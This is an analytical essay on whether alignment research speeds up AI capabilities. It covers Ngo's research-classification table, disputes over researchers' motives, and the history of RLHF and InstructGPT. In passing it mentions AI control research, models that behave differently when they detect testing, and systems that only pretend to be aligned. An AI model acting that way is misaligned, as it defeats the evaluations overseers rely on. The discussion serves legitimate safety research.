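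### People judging their own work

People usually answer these questions about research they already want to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their questionnaire for five example papers, at least two of which were their own. One of their own papers introduced a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To speed up the experiments, the team had modified a widely used software library so that a language model could generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika disclosed this and said it contributed to general capabilities research, but they left the box about general goals such as efficiency unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

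They may well have been right about that. But in two other examples they also named a possible gain in capabilities and then explained why it did not count. For their own paper on anomaly detection, they said that the technique it might improve had not yet used much from the field. For adversarial training, they said that the gains came from other people's research and would probably not go much further. Both explanations are plausible, and both favour the papers they concern.

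The counterfactual question makes this easy to do. In the second row of the table, the project gained nothing. If its team says that capabilities researchers would have made two of the three units of progress anyway, only one unit counts, and the project now cuts the delay to 1.8 years. This adjustment is correct if the claim is true, but the team may not ask how much of the alignment gain would also have happened anyway.

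Ngo believes this habit did a great deal of damage. In *What just happened?*, he writes that differential impact began as a background consideration in alignment research and became much more important once people started to justify research directions by their consequences. There are so many ways the future could go, or the past could have gone, that people can always find one in which their work helps. Ngo gives an example from his own record, when he strongly downvoted an early post about criticising AI companies, he thinks because he feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

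Kulveit, replying to Ngo, doubts that cleverness protects anyone, since clever people produce better justifications. He thinks money and status gradually lead people to believe their work is harmless or helpful, without their ever deciding to deceive anyone. Another commenter has trained himself to think "IT'S A TRAP" whenever he feels drawn towards conventional status, but suspects that most people learn to do this only through bad experience.

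These are good reasons not to let researchers be the only judges of their own projects, but they don't make the questions themselves wrong, since an outsider with nothing to gain could ask them too. Nielsen's independent evaluators would help, as long as they didn't all come from the same small community as the researchers. Ngo suggests that people state publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and then either admit it when events disprove one or announce that their reasons have changed. For example, a team that defends a paper by saying companies would have found the result within a year could publish that prediction, and a year later anyone could check whether companies had found something similar.

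### Timing a stock-market bubble

Ngo's other objection, which would apply even to honest researchers, is that people should be very sceptical of anyone who argues that one more project will do good on the margin. Ngo compares this argument to an offer from an investment manager who believes the stock market is in a bubble but proposes to keep a client's money in it until just before prices fall. Both outcomes depend on many other people's decisions, which are linked to one's own, and anyone who misjudges them also makes the bubble bigger.

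The invented numbers in the table show how this could happen. In the first case, one project reduces alignment's delay by 0.3 years. Suppose seven teams reason the same way and each run such a project. Alignment then finishes in 1.8 years, about five weeks before capabilities. But dangerous AI arrives in 1.9 years instead of four, so anyone preparing laws, institutions or defences outside AI research loses more than two years. If alignment research was already completing 20 units a year, the seven projects bring dangerous AI forward by as much and leave alignment two years late.

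Ngo therefore advises people to choose as though they were deciding for a much wider group, because others may copy them or be reasoning the same way. He also thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. Someone following this advice would be less likely to join a harmful organisation to limit the damage, or to justify racing "because we're the good guys". He admits the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions.

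Ngo's comparison with a bubble fits some projects better than others. An investor who stays out of the market loses only money, but if every careful researcher stayed out of alignment, the field would have no careful researchers. Timing also matters much less when a project adds almost nothing to capabilities, because even seventy such projects would barely change when AI arrives. The comparison is most convincing against proposals to speed up AI now and make up for it later, such as the proposal to use up an overhang. For projects in between, multiplying the expected effects by the number of teams likely to reason the same way gives a better answer than looking at one project alone.

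## Sorting research by its aims and methods

Forecasts of whether a project will advance capabilities or alignment are often wrong, and the people who make them usually want the project to go ahead. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo tries to avoid such forecasts by asking what researchers study and how they study it. A reader can often answer both questions from a project's own paper.

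### Ngo's table

Ngo sorts research on two scales. The first is which cases researchers care about, from a model's average behaviour, to its behaviour in fairly bad cases, to the worst thing it might ever do. The second is what they want to achieve. Engineers mainly want to make something work, behaviourist scientists want to explain what a model does, and cognitivist scientists want to explain what happens inside it.

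| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. Optimisation science is the study of the algorithms that adjust a model as it learns. Adversarial robustness research aims to make models resist inputs designed to fool them, and AI control research aims to stop models from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. Concept-based interpretability research searches a network for concepts people already have, while mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the network's computations. Agent foundations is the theory of idealised agents that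 MIRI kept private.

Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top-left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner. He would like more researchers to move towards the alignment corner. He still counts most machine-learning research as applications research, which is near neither corner.

He admits that the placements are subjective. Adversarial robustness has attracted plenty of rigorous science, for example, but he puts it under engineering because the best defences are makeshift. He also doesn't say how to weigh one scale against the other. If each step down or to the right counts as one point, scaling scores 0, RLHF and optimisation science score 1, AI control and mechanistic interpretability score 3, and agent foundations scores 4. Adversarial robustness, scalable oversight and concept-based interpretability all score 2, though they have little in common.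 DeepSeek's proof verifier is a form of scalable oversight, so it falls in the exact centre of the table. The table clearly classifies work that few people argue over, such as scaling, but is much less informative about disputed work.

### Why worst cases, and why cognition

Ngo justifies the first scale mainly by comparing alignment to computer security. He adds that rare failures are hard to study even in present models. Attacking a model reveals only the faults that the attackers are skilled enough to provoke. A mathematical proof of safety would cover every case, but researchers would need major breakthroughs just to state the interesting properties precisely. Ngo leaves open whether methods that fix the worst behaviour of today's models will help with more capable ones.

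Ngo includes the second scale because nobody understands neural networks well enough to say much about how they work. He limits it to the study of cognition, rather than all scientific study of deep learning, because he expects most research on optimisers to produce better optimisers but little understanding of trained models.

Ngo thinks machine learning is now where psychology was in the 1950s. Behaviourists of the time, such as B. F. Skinner, held that scientists could study only behaviour, not mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses to stimuli could not explain how people cope with a huge range of new sentences, and Jane Goodall and others watched animals do things that rewards and punishments did not explain. A description of behaviour may be enough for a narrow system. But if a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, people will struggle to predict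 what it will do in a new one without knowing what is going on inside it. They also can't infer its motives from its behaviour, which Ngo regards as the core of the alignment problem.

The parallel supports studying cognition as well as behaviour, as psychologists ended up doing. It gives less support to ranking one above the other, and it doesn't show that knowledge of cognition will mostly serve safety. For example, Venhoff and colleagues studied what happens inside models, and their most useful finding was about how models come to reason better.

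### Sorting by the researcher's goal

One commenter on *Defining alignment research* prefers a simpler rule. Research is alignment research if it mainly aims to make AI aligned, and capabilities research if it mainly aims to make AI more capable. The commenter argues that people usually say what their goals are, and that researchers can judge their own goals more easily than they can place themselves in Ngo's table. The commenter mainly wants to persuade people to change what they think about at work. Someone who wakes up wondering how to train an AGI could instead assume that colleagues will train one using standard alignment methods, and ask whether it would be aligned.

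Ngo replies that the rule gives odd results. Under it, training a frontier model counts as alignment research if the team does it to give alignment researchers something to study. Ngo thinks Chris Olah, who led mechanistic interpretability at Anthropic, has done more for alignment than almost anyone. But even after talking to Olah, Ngo can't say whether he is motivated more by concern about alignment or by curiosity about neural networks. Someone reading a stranger's paper would know even less about the writer's motives. Ngo also worries that funders who used the rule would reward applicants for saying the right things, and he points out that many great discoveries came from people who were simply fascinated by their subject.

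The commenter would classify work done purely out of curiosity as basic science, not alignment or capabilities research, and agrees that funders should judge a proposal by how useful it looks. Another participant would still prefer that an interpretability team hire someone who cares how AI turns out, because such people aim for results that others can use. A further reply described Olah's work as "approximately irrelevant to alignment" and attributed this to the motivation behind it. So the goal-based rule is reasonable as career advice but doesn't help funders or readers much. People who accept Ngo's table can still disagree about whether a given body of work has been useful.

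### Four amendments

A later reviewer of *Defining alignment research* thinks Ngo's two scales point the right way, but would reword both and add two more:

- Mechanism against surface replaces cognition against behaviour. A researcher can work with a model's internals and learn only that changing some setting improves performance. That is still a surface finding, because it doesn't explain why.
- Robust against fragile replaces worst case against average case. It is unclear what an average should be taken over, and rare failures can have systematic causes. Fragile methods work if people can repair the system after each failure. People need robust methods when they can't afford a single one.
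- Two-body against one-body is new. Alignment is a relation between an AI and one or more people, and people are themselves confused about what they want. The reviewer hopes for one theory of agents that covers both.
- Precise against vague is also new. Precision is not enough by itself. Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, are precise but don't explain the mechanism.

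The reviewer concedes that work at the better end of most of these scales also helps capabilities, but still prefers it because work at the other end is often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. Developers can build a very capable system by trial and error because they learn from each failure, but they can't make a system safe that way if the first serious failure is fatal.

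This is a better defence of the table than Ngo's own, because it doesn't require alignment research to be harmless. But it depends on the premise about fatal failures. Someone who expects many survivable warnings before any catastrophe has much less reason to favour robust methods over fragile ones.

The reviewer used to apply another rule, that people building a dangerous machine should add the parts that make it dangerous last. For AI, this means starting with the parts of a theory of agents that nobody could use to build an agent. The reviewer now thinks there may be too little time to work in that order.

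### Kinds of progress and kinds of risk

Ngo's table puts all capabilities research in one category, whereas *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* separates improvements within a paradigm from discoveries that start a new one. Tuning the settings of an existing architecture is an improvement within a paradigm, while a better architecture, or a general regularity such as a scaling law, may start a new one. The post also argues that "interpretability" is too broad to judge as a whole and that each technique should be considered separately.

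This division complicates Ngo's table. Engineers probably make most of the small improvements, while people who look for underlying principles seem more likely to find a new paradigm. If so, work near the table's alignment corner would rarely advance capabilities but might occasionally advance them a great deal. Soares conceded something similar about agent foundations.

A commenter on the post worries more about indirect effects, where people see a promising result, invest in products, and then look for further gains to stay ahead of competitors. The commenter considers any technical work risky if someone could expect it to help them build more powerful AI within ten years. Two kinds of work seem safer by this standard: demonstrations of known weaknesses, such as simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs, and theory that does not apply to existing models.

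Another refinement is to replace the single scale with separate ratings for each risk and benefit. Scalable oversight gives an AI system more accurate feedback, so it lowers the risk that the system learns the wrong goals from bad feedback. It also makes AI easier to sell, which may bring forward misuse, arms races and AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. Separate ratings let people say that scalable oversight reduces one risk and may increase others without first deciding whether it is safety research. However, people must forecast effects again, which Ngo's table was meant to avoid, and they still need to weigh the risks against each other before choosing a project.

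### A test on pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers would spend less effort on reverse-engineering whole networks and more on problems where progress would be useful soon. One such problem is that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Research on models that behave well only under test belongs towards the worst-case side of the table, because such a model could do serious harm later. The row is harder to choose. The researchers look inside the model, as cognitivists do, but they aim to fix a fault, as engineers do. Ngo's rows combine what people study with why they study it, and in this case the two suggest different rows. The reviewer's version makes the choice clearer, because it classes a fix that works for unknown reasons as a surface result,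 unlike an explanation of how the model recognises a test.

Ngo criticised the new approach as a step away from principled science. He sorted the field into people who no longer try to make models more aligned and mostly hope to influence politics, people who try to align models through engineering, and people who try to align them through science. He gave two signs of the scientific approach: it might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, people will know in advance that it will. He said research on models that behave differently when tested could be part of an engineering fix, but could also drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

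Under this scheme, he counted AI control and methods for overseeing AI as mostly engineering. In his 2024 table both were science, and AI control was only one step from the alignment corner. He said that scientific versions of such work are possible but that people mostly do the engineering versions. That may be true, but it means somebody has to judge how principled each project is, because the name of its field doesn't determine its place in the table.

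A DeepMind safety researcher replied that engineering, in Ngo's broad sense, accounts for the vast majority of progress in the world and includes much of what most people call science. The researcher also found it hard to reconcile Ngo's view that the chance of catastrophe is below 50 per cent with his doubt that many modest improvements reliably help. If the outcome is still open, the researcher argued, each modest improvement should raise the chance of a good one. Ngo answered that such improvements might help, but only with luck, and that engineering can also easily do harm. Only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability seemed robustly good to him in AI safety. The researcher thought any part of the field, including the scientific part, had at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse.

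The DeepMind researcher has the stronger argument. Science can backfire too, as MIRI feared its agent-foundations results might. Ngo's preference makes most sense for someone who thinks alignment can't be achieved by trial and error, and the reviewer's argument depends on the same premise.

### Who is working on superintelligence

A second test came in June 2026, when the forum post *PSA* claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its two authors had met someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community did. They listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered academics and independent researchers, and "probably" a new organisation called Sequent as working on it directly. They classed evaluations, AI control, policy and demonstrations of misbehaviour as indirect work. After objections, they called their original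 title needlessly provocative and said they had no strong view on where to draw the line. They added that they weren't criticising anyone, since neither of them works on alignment.

One commenter estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, including people who improve the oversight of current models, study how training generalises, or look inside networks. The commenter expects many of their methods to remain useful as AI becomes more powerful, and thinks it would stretch the definition to exclude incremental work because it may not scale for ever. Another asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability counted as alignment work when research building on existing interpretability methods did not. To this commenter, any contact with a frontier model seemed to disqualify people. A reply said the reasoning was probably that the easiest ways to align today's models rely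 on the models being weak, so those methods will stop working later.

Much of the disagreement comes from people defining the goal in two ways. Some want methods that work at any level of capability. Others want to align the first superintelligent systems and have them help align their successors. By the first standard, the list in *PSA* is arguably too long, since it includes debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a judge decides. One commenter says debate clearly doesn't scale indefinitely. By the second standard, the list leaves out a lot of people.

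Ngo's table doesn't settle the headcount, because it has no scale for how capable the systems are that a method must handle. The table puts AI control next to the alignment corner, while *PSA* leaves it off the list. The two agree about theory, since Ngo would place a search for guarantees about a network's worst behaviour, based on its internal workings, close to the bottom-right corner.

Organisations are harder to place than projects. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) describes Sequent as a nonprofit formed by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory. It plans a portfolio of neglected research and hopes to give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Sequent says it put these projects in one organisation because it expects them to interact and mix. If they do, a result might begin as theory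 and end as a training method, moving from one corner of the table towards the other.

Commenters on the same post also argued about whether theory deserves its privileged place. One said that new sciences have usually grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, with the deep theory coming later. Another gave general relativity as a counterexample, because Einstein worked out nearly all of it from principles. The first replied that relativity was the well-known exception, and that physicists needed experimental reactors to measure quantities they could not derive. But those physicists already knew that a chain reaction would grow once each fission caused more than one other on average. The reactor history is a good argument for doing theory and experiments together, though it does little to reassure anyone who thinks the decisive experiment would kill everyone.

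### Giving up "alignment research" as a rallying cry

Ngo tried for some time to save the division. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026), he was already arguing that progress comes from developing new concepts until they can replace the old ones. In a later comment, he asks whether anyone could ever have drawn the line clearly enough to decide whom to ostracise. He adds that if the two kinds of research are so similar, it is hard to justify calling one extremely good and the other extremely bad.

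By August 2026, Ngo had given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He writes in *What just happened?* that the term has become "too corrupted", a view he came to while tracing how people at AI companies had used it to justify work that advanced capabilities. He still thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important, and that most progress on it comes from people close to the alignment community. But he no longer wants to promote the field as a whole or trust its consensus about which research helps.

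He partly blames a chain of justification. Some work is aimed directly at the hard parts of alignment, some is meant to lead to more of that work, and some is meant to support the second kind. Each link may be defensible. But if people treat the supporting work as a central example of alignment research, others can justify projects by saying that they support it, and nobody may ever get back to the hard problem. Asking how many steps separate a project from that problem is a useful check, and it is easier to apply to a single paper than Ngo's table.

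In place of that division, he argues that research is robustly valuable insofar as it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. He thinks criticising powerful people when few others would, or giving up money, prestige or power, is better evidence of integrity than generosity is. He also wants influential researchers to publish honest accounts of what they got wrong.

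In 2024, Ngo objected that sorting research by motive makes it easy to favour one's own group, and said people should judge the research itself. His second condition, integrity, fits poorly with that view, because readers can't judge a stranger's integrity from a paper any more than they can tell whether the stranger cares about alignment. The new standard may help people decide whom to fund or work for, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a result is alignment research, a question Ngo no longer seems to want answered.

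### Replies to Ngo

Jan Kulveit doubts that people can identify integrity in the way Ngo hopes. One of Ngo's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and publicly warned about the risks. Kulveit says people listened partly because Kokotajlo had worked there. Someone with even more foresight would never have joined, and few people would have noticed. Kulveit also thinks most people can't keep giving up status and money, and would rather change the incentives. His own group in Prague had trouble keeping staff and finding funds after it kept quiet about its ideas.

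Ngo answers that communities which give credit for steps not taken will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. He is trying to influence a few potential leaders rather than the average researcher. He also accepts that the prestige and money he got from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of his advice. This concession is fair, but it doesn't solve Kulveit's problem. Outsiders will find it hard to credit the right person if they can't tell someone who turned down a job from someone who was never offered it.

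Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable-oversight team, objects to the other condition. In reply to *What just happened?*, Marks argues that Ngo's approach would be bad for science because it restricts which questions researchers may ask. According to Marks, anyone who studies alignment seriously will run into questions about capabilities, and researchers who avoid those questions do worse work. Marks argues that keeping the answers secret also slows science.

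Marks also defends trying simple methods first. Ngo had criticised researchers for working on RLHF when their real interest was in more ambitious methods such as debate. But a team that skipped RLHF and got good results with debate would not know whether the debate had helped or whether the human labels alone would have done as well. Marks also thinks that practical uses are a good test of whether an insight is real, and that Ngo overrates his own ability to recognise progress without them.

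Ngo denies wanting to restrict which questions researchers ask, and says this is why he proposes a more scientific approach instead of a tighter definition of alignment. He welcomes research on "double descent", in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as it grows, even though it is quite relevant to capabilities. He objects to research that tests only whether a method works, because the result provides so little information. Marks compares debate with RLHF to find out why a method works, which Ngo should welcome, so the two are closer on this point than they first appear.

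Ngo and Marks still disagree strongly about how to recognise deep science. Ngo thinks agent foundations is making very important progress. In 2024 he expected the big breakthroughs in alignment to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, but he says he now understands why other scientists can take decades to recognise a breakthrough. If recognition takes that long, funders can't use it to tell deep science from an intellectual fad, and Marks's demand for practical results looks more reasonable. But companies will also pay for practical results, so research that meets his demand will often advance capabilities.

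Marks suggests another way to check motives, which is to ask whether a researcher would be glad for every AI developer to have the result. A researcher who would be glad is probably not just trying to help their own company win. Marks admits to publishing less than before, partly because some of the work is tied to Anthropic's training methods or would make models more valuable to competitors. The check can reveal loyalty to one company, but a result that speeds up every developer equally would pass it.

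Ngo also wants a norm of treating appeals to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisations unless the person making them has already shown a lot of integrity. One commenter replied that this norm would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies. Another shared Ngo's worry about self-deception but concluded instead that people should rely more on standard methods, such as ordinary economic reasoning, because these are easier for others to check than virtues are, and because people disagree about which virtues matter.

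## What training on human feedback did to AI progress

Much of this dispute over counterfactuals is about RLHF. People worried about AI developed the method as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, which drew enormous investment into AI. If alignment research has ever greatly sped up capabilities, it probably did so through RLHF. Several of the people involved have publicly explained their aims, and they disagree about how much difference RLHF made.

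### How the method works

Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and then on summaries of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to almost any written request in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next token in text that came mostly from the internet. A model like that often continues a request instead of carrying it out. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story-writing assignments.

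The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came partly from customers and partly from the contractors themselves. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This is ordinary supervised training.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had given. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
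3. The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 prompts from customers, and an algorithm adjusted it so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. Nobody labelled anything at this stage.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. If it scores two answers *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

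1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

For example, an option that leads by two points has a predicted 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

Because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, the third stage can find answers that score well and that nobody would like. To discourage this, the team subtracted a penalty from each score:

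β log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)).

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the current model gives answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the probability that the first-stage model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the first-stage model would almost never give needs a much higher score to be worth producing.

### What the raters preferred

The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They still did when the team added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. The table shows how often raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to other models of the same size.

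| Alternative to InstructGPT | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised training on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The extra training also took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, it was better to spend more on aligning existing models than on training larger ones. They meant this as an argument for alignment research, but it would appeal just as much to someone who only wanted to sell a better product.

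The experiment shows that RLHF made GPT-3 much more useful to the raters, but it gives little sign of new underlying ability. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages despite very little training on either, but GPT-3 could already do both with more careful prompting. RLHF on its own lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

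The experiment was close to a pure gain in alignment, in the narrow sense of the word, because the model became more likely to do what people asked without becoming much more capable. This also made it commercially important, since GPT-3 had abilities that most customers could not easily use, and RLHF made them available to anyone who could type a request.

### Whether InstructGPT was tuned to its raters

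Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks the comparison with the much larger GPT-3 probably exaggerates the gain, because the team trained InstructGPT to please its raters and then had the same raters judge it. The team had partly anticipated this, and two tests showed that the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. In the first, new contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. In the second, the team divided those original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on.

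But both sets of contractors came from the same suppliers, and both judged requests that other people had written. A model could learn to give answers that look good to paid raters in general but are less useful to the customer. The team suspected, for example, that InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly because the contractors were told to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this.

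In *What just happened?*, Ngo relies on the comparison between the 1.3-billion-parameter model and GPT-3. He at first thought Barnes's objection made little difference, but later conceded in a comment that allowing for it could plausibly bring the hundredfold advantage "a long way down". The results from the second group of contractors suggest that he may have conceded too much, at least about preferences between answers. The experiment did not test whether real customers would have seen the same advantage.

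### Would supervised training have been enough?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant for the public instead of a tool for developers, it was easy to access, and few people had noticed how good language models already were. In his view, RLHF was a minor improvement, and supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thinks people would soon have noticed the progress anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

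Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This was too strong because, as Christiano pointed out, OpenAI had also improved the underlying model in the meantime. Habryka's better argument was that RLHF makes it easier to control what a chatbot says. Writing example dialogues that cover everything it shouldn't say is laborious, whereas RLHF lets a company mark down whatever its raters object to. Offensive remarks had been a big problem for earlier chatbots. Another commenter suggested that supervised training and RLHF differ only modestly in the quality of their good answers, and more in how well they prevent bad ones. Companies care a great deal about bad answers when they decide whether to release a product.

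Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT experiment, but he misdescribes it. He quotes OpenAI's statement that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and inserts a note that this GPT-3 had received supervised training. If it had, the result would almost refute Christiano. But Ouyang and colleagues report this result for GPT-3 without supervised training. They used the supervised model as the common baseline in their charts, which may explain the mistake.

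In the third row of the table, which compares models of the same size, raters preferred RLHF to supervised training alone 73 per cent of the time. That is a large margin, given that any two raters agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. The result is hard to reconcile with the statement by Christiano, one of the experiment's main contributors, that imitation works "nearly as well". In his favour, the supervised model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company determined to do without RLHF would have collected more and better examples.

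Christiano preferred to compare two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and said he had seen only modest differences between them. OpenAI trained the second with RLHF and released it a few days before ChatGPT. It trained the first to imitate those model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. This comparison has two problems. The later model may have had other improvements, which would exaggerate the effect of RLHF. And the earlier one had also learned from people's ratings, so the comparison says little about what a company could do without human feedback. (Some people use "RLHF" broadly enough to include both.)

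The other evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile and unhinged replies. Habryka thought it showed what happens when a company uses the next best alternative to RLHF, and that no company could make money from such a product. *What just happened?* also cites Bing and says flatly that Microsoft did not use RLHF. In the original discussion, this was a guess by the writer Gwern, who also noted that users were attacking Bing through its search results, which ordinary tests of a model's answers don't cover. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Bing badly. Bing repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of them used RLHF, according to the commenter. Habryka found poor data a plausible explanation but remained somewhat sceptical.

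RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and safer to release. Nobody has shown that OpenAI needed RLHF to launch a successful chatbot, and Bing is weak evidence because it differed from ChatGPT in so many other ways.

### Who else would have done it?

Christiano argued that even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, somebody would have developed the method sooner or later. He said that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety, and might not have worked on it if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial products. Habryka wanted evidence from a company with no connection to Christiano's circle.

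Ngo's history covers the two most obvious candidates, the first of which is DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving had started the larger team at OpenAI that applied RLHF to language models. He then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presented it as an improvement in alignment. Ngo says the work later became important for Gemini, Google's main family of models. He quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that he had expected RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy", but that a real chatbot turned out to need it. If Hassabis remembers this correctly, DeepMind might well have taken longer to try RLHF without Irving.

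The second is Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Its first paper proposed studying alignment by trying to make a general language assistant helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the paper as a proposal to use assistants as a testbed, and they borrowed its three criteria for InstructGPT. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed to align, so Anthropic was inventing a product to have something to study. A second Anthropic paper then trained an assistant with RLHF. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the company had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race.

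Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF would have appeared soon even if OpenAI had released nothing. But people from the same small community were involved in all three projects, and Ngo says they were all justifying the work by saying that someone else would do it. Each of them may have been right, because the others were doing it, but the argument works for the group as a whole only if engineers with no interest in alignment would have used human feedback at about the same time. LaMDA suggests that Google could build a decent chatbot without RLHF, but Google had not turned it into anything like ChatGPT.

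Habryka also complained of a double standard. He recalled people telling him, before ChatGPT, that their work on RLHF was valuable because it might not happen otherwise. Christiano replied that he had never thought this, and that doing something earlier has value even if it would have happened anyway. That is true, but doing something earlier can also bring its harms sooner. If early RLHF work gave alignment researchers a head start, it may have given product teams one too.

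Christiano's partial answer is that his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, so the research benefits came first. But few of those benefits arrived early. He wanted RLHF mainly as a foundation for more ambitious methods, such as debate, and he admits that these did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than proved necessary. He considers this the strongest argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied methods suited to small models in the meantime.

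### How far the motives can be trusted

Ngo claims more broadly that many people at these companies were rationalising. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. Schulman presented it partly as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A former team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". In a reply to Ngo, a researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved at the time that honesty was a poor reason for the project.

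Ngo also finds it suspicious that alignment researchers defended language models as safer than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and then applied reinforcement learning to language models. This is weaker evidence than he suggests. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after the model answered one prompt and received one score, and the model was penalized for moving away from its supervised starting point. People who feared reinforcement learning were mostly thinking of agents that learn to pursue goals over many steps. Someone could sincerely object to training such agents and still see little danger in how InstructGPT was trained.

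Ngo has revised parts of the history since publishing it. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which helped persuade other researchers that larger models would keep improving. He retracted that claim after commenters pointed to evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one reported hearing that Amodei had opposed publishing it.

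Another reader told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of such work, had liked the RLHF research. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Someone else then pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text, because its researchers realised that optimising too hard against a reward model makes the results worse, and measured how much. The correction makes Yudkowsky's praise weaker evidence that the original work was a reasonable bet, though the follow-up paper's finding is a real piece of safety knowledge that came out of RLHF.

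None of this settles whether RLHF did harm, because a person with bad motives can do useful work. Christiano could also have been sincere about all his reasons even if he was wrong about supervised training. Ngo has a stronger point when he complains that Christiano omitted the InstructGPT result from his defence, since it was the best public evidence on the comparison Christiano was making.

### Better products, more investment and faster research

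People who say that RLHF "accelerated AI" may mean that it improved the product, attracted investment, or sped up research on more capable models. The InstructGPT experiment is good evidence that RLHF improved the product, but it can't show how much investment followed or what that investment achieved.

Habryka estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to AI spending, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka, it turned out, was counting all AI spending that year, including spending inside companies such as Google, and he put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion is 2 to 5 per cent of that total, and Christiano said he would probably accept the estimate.

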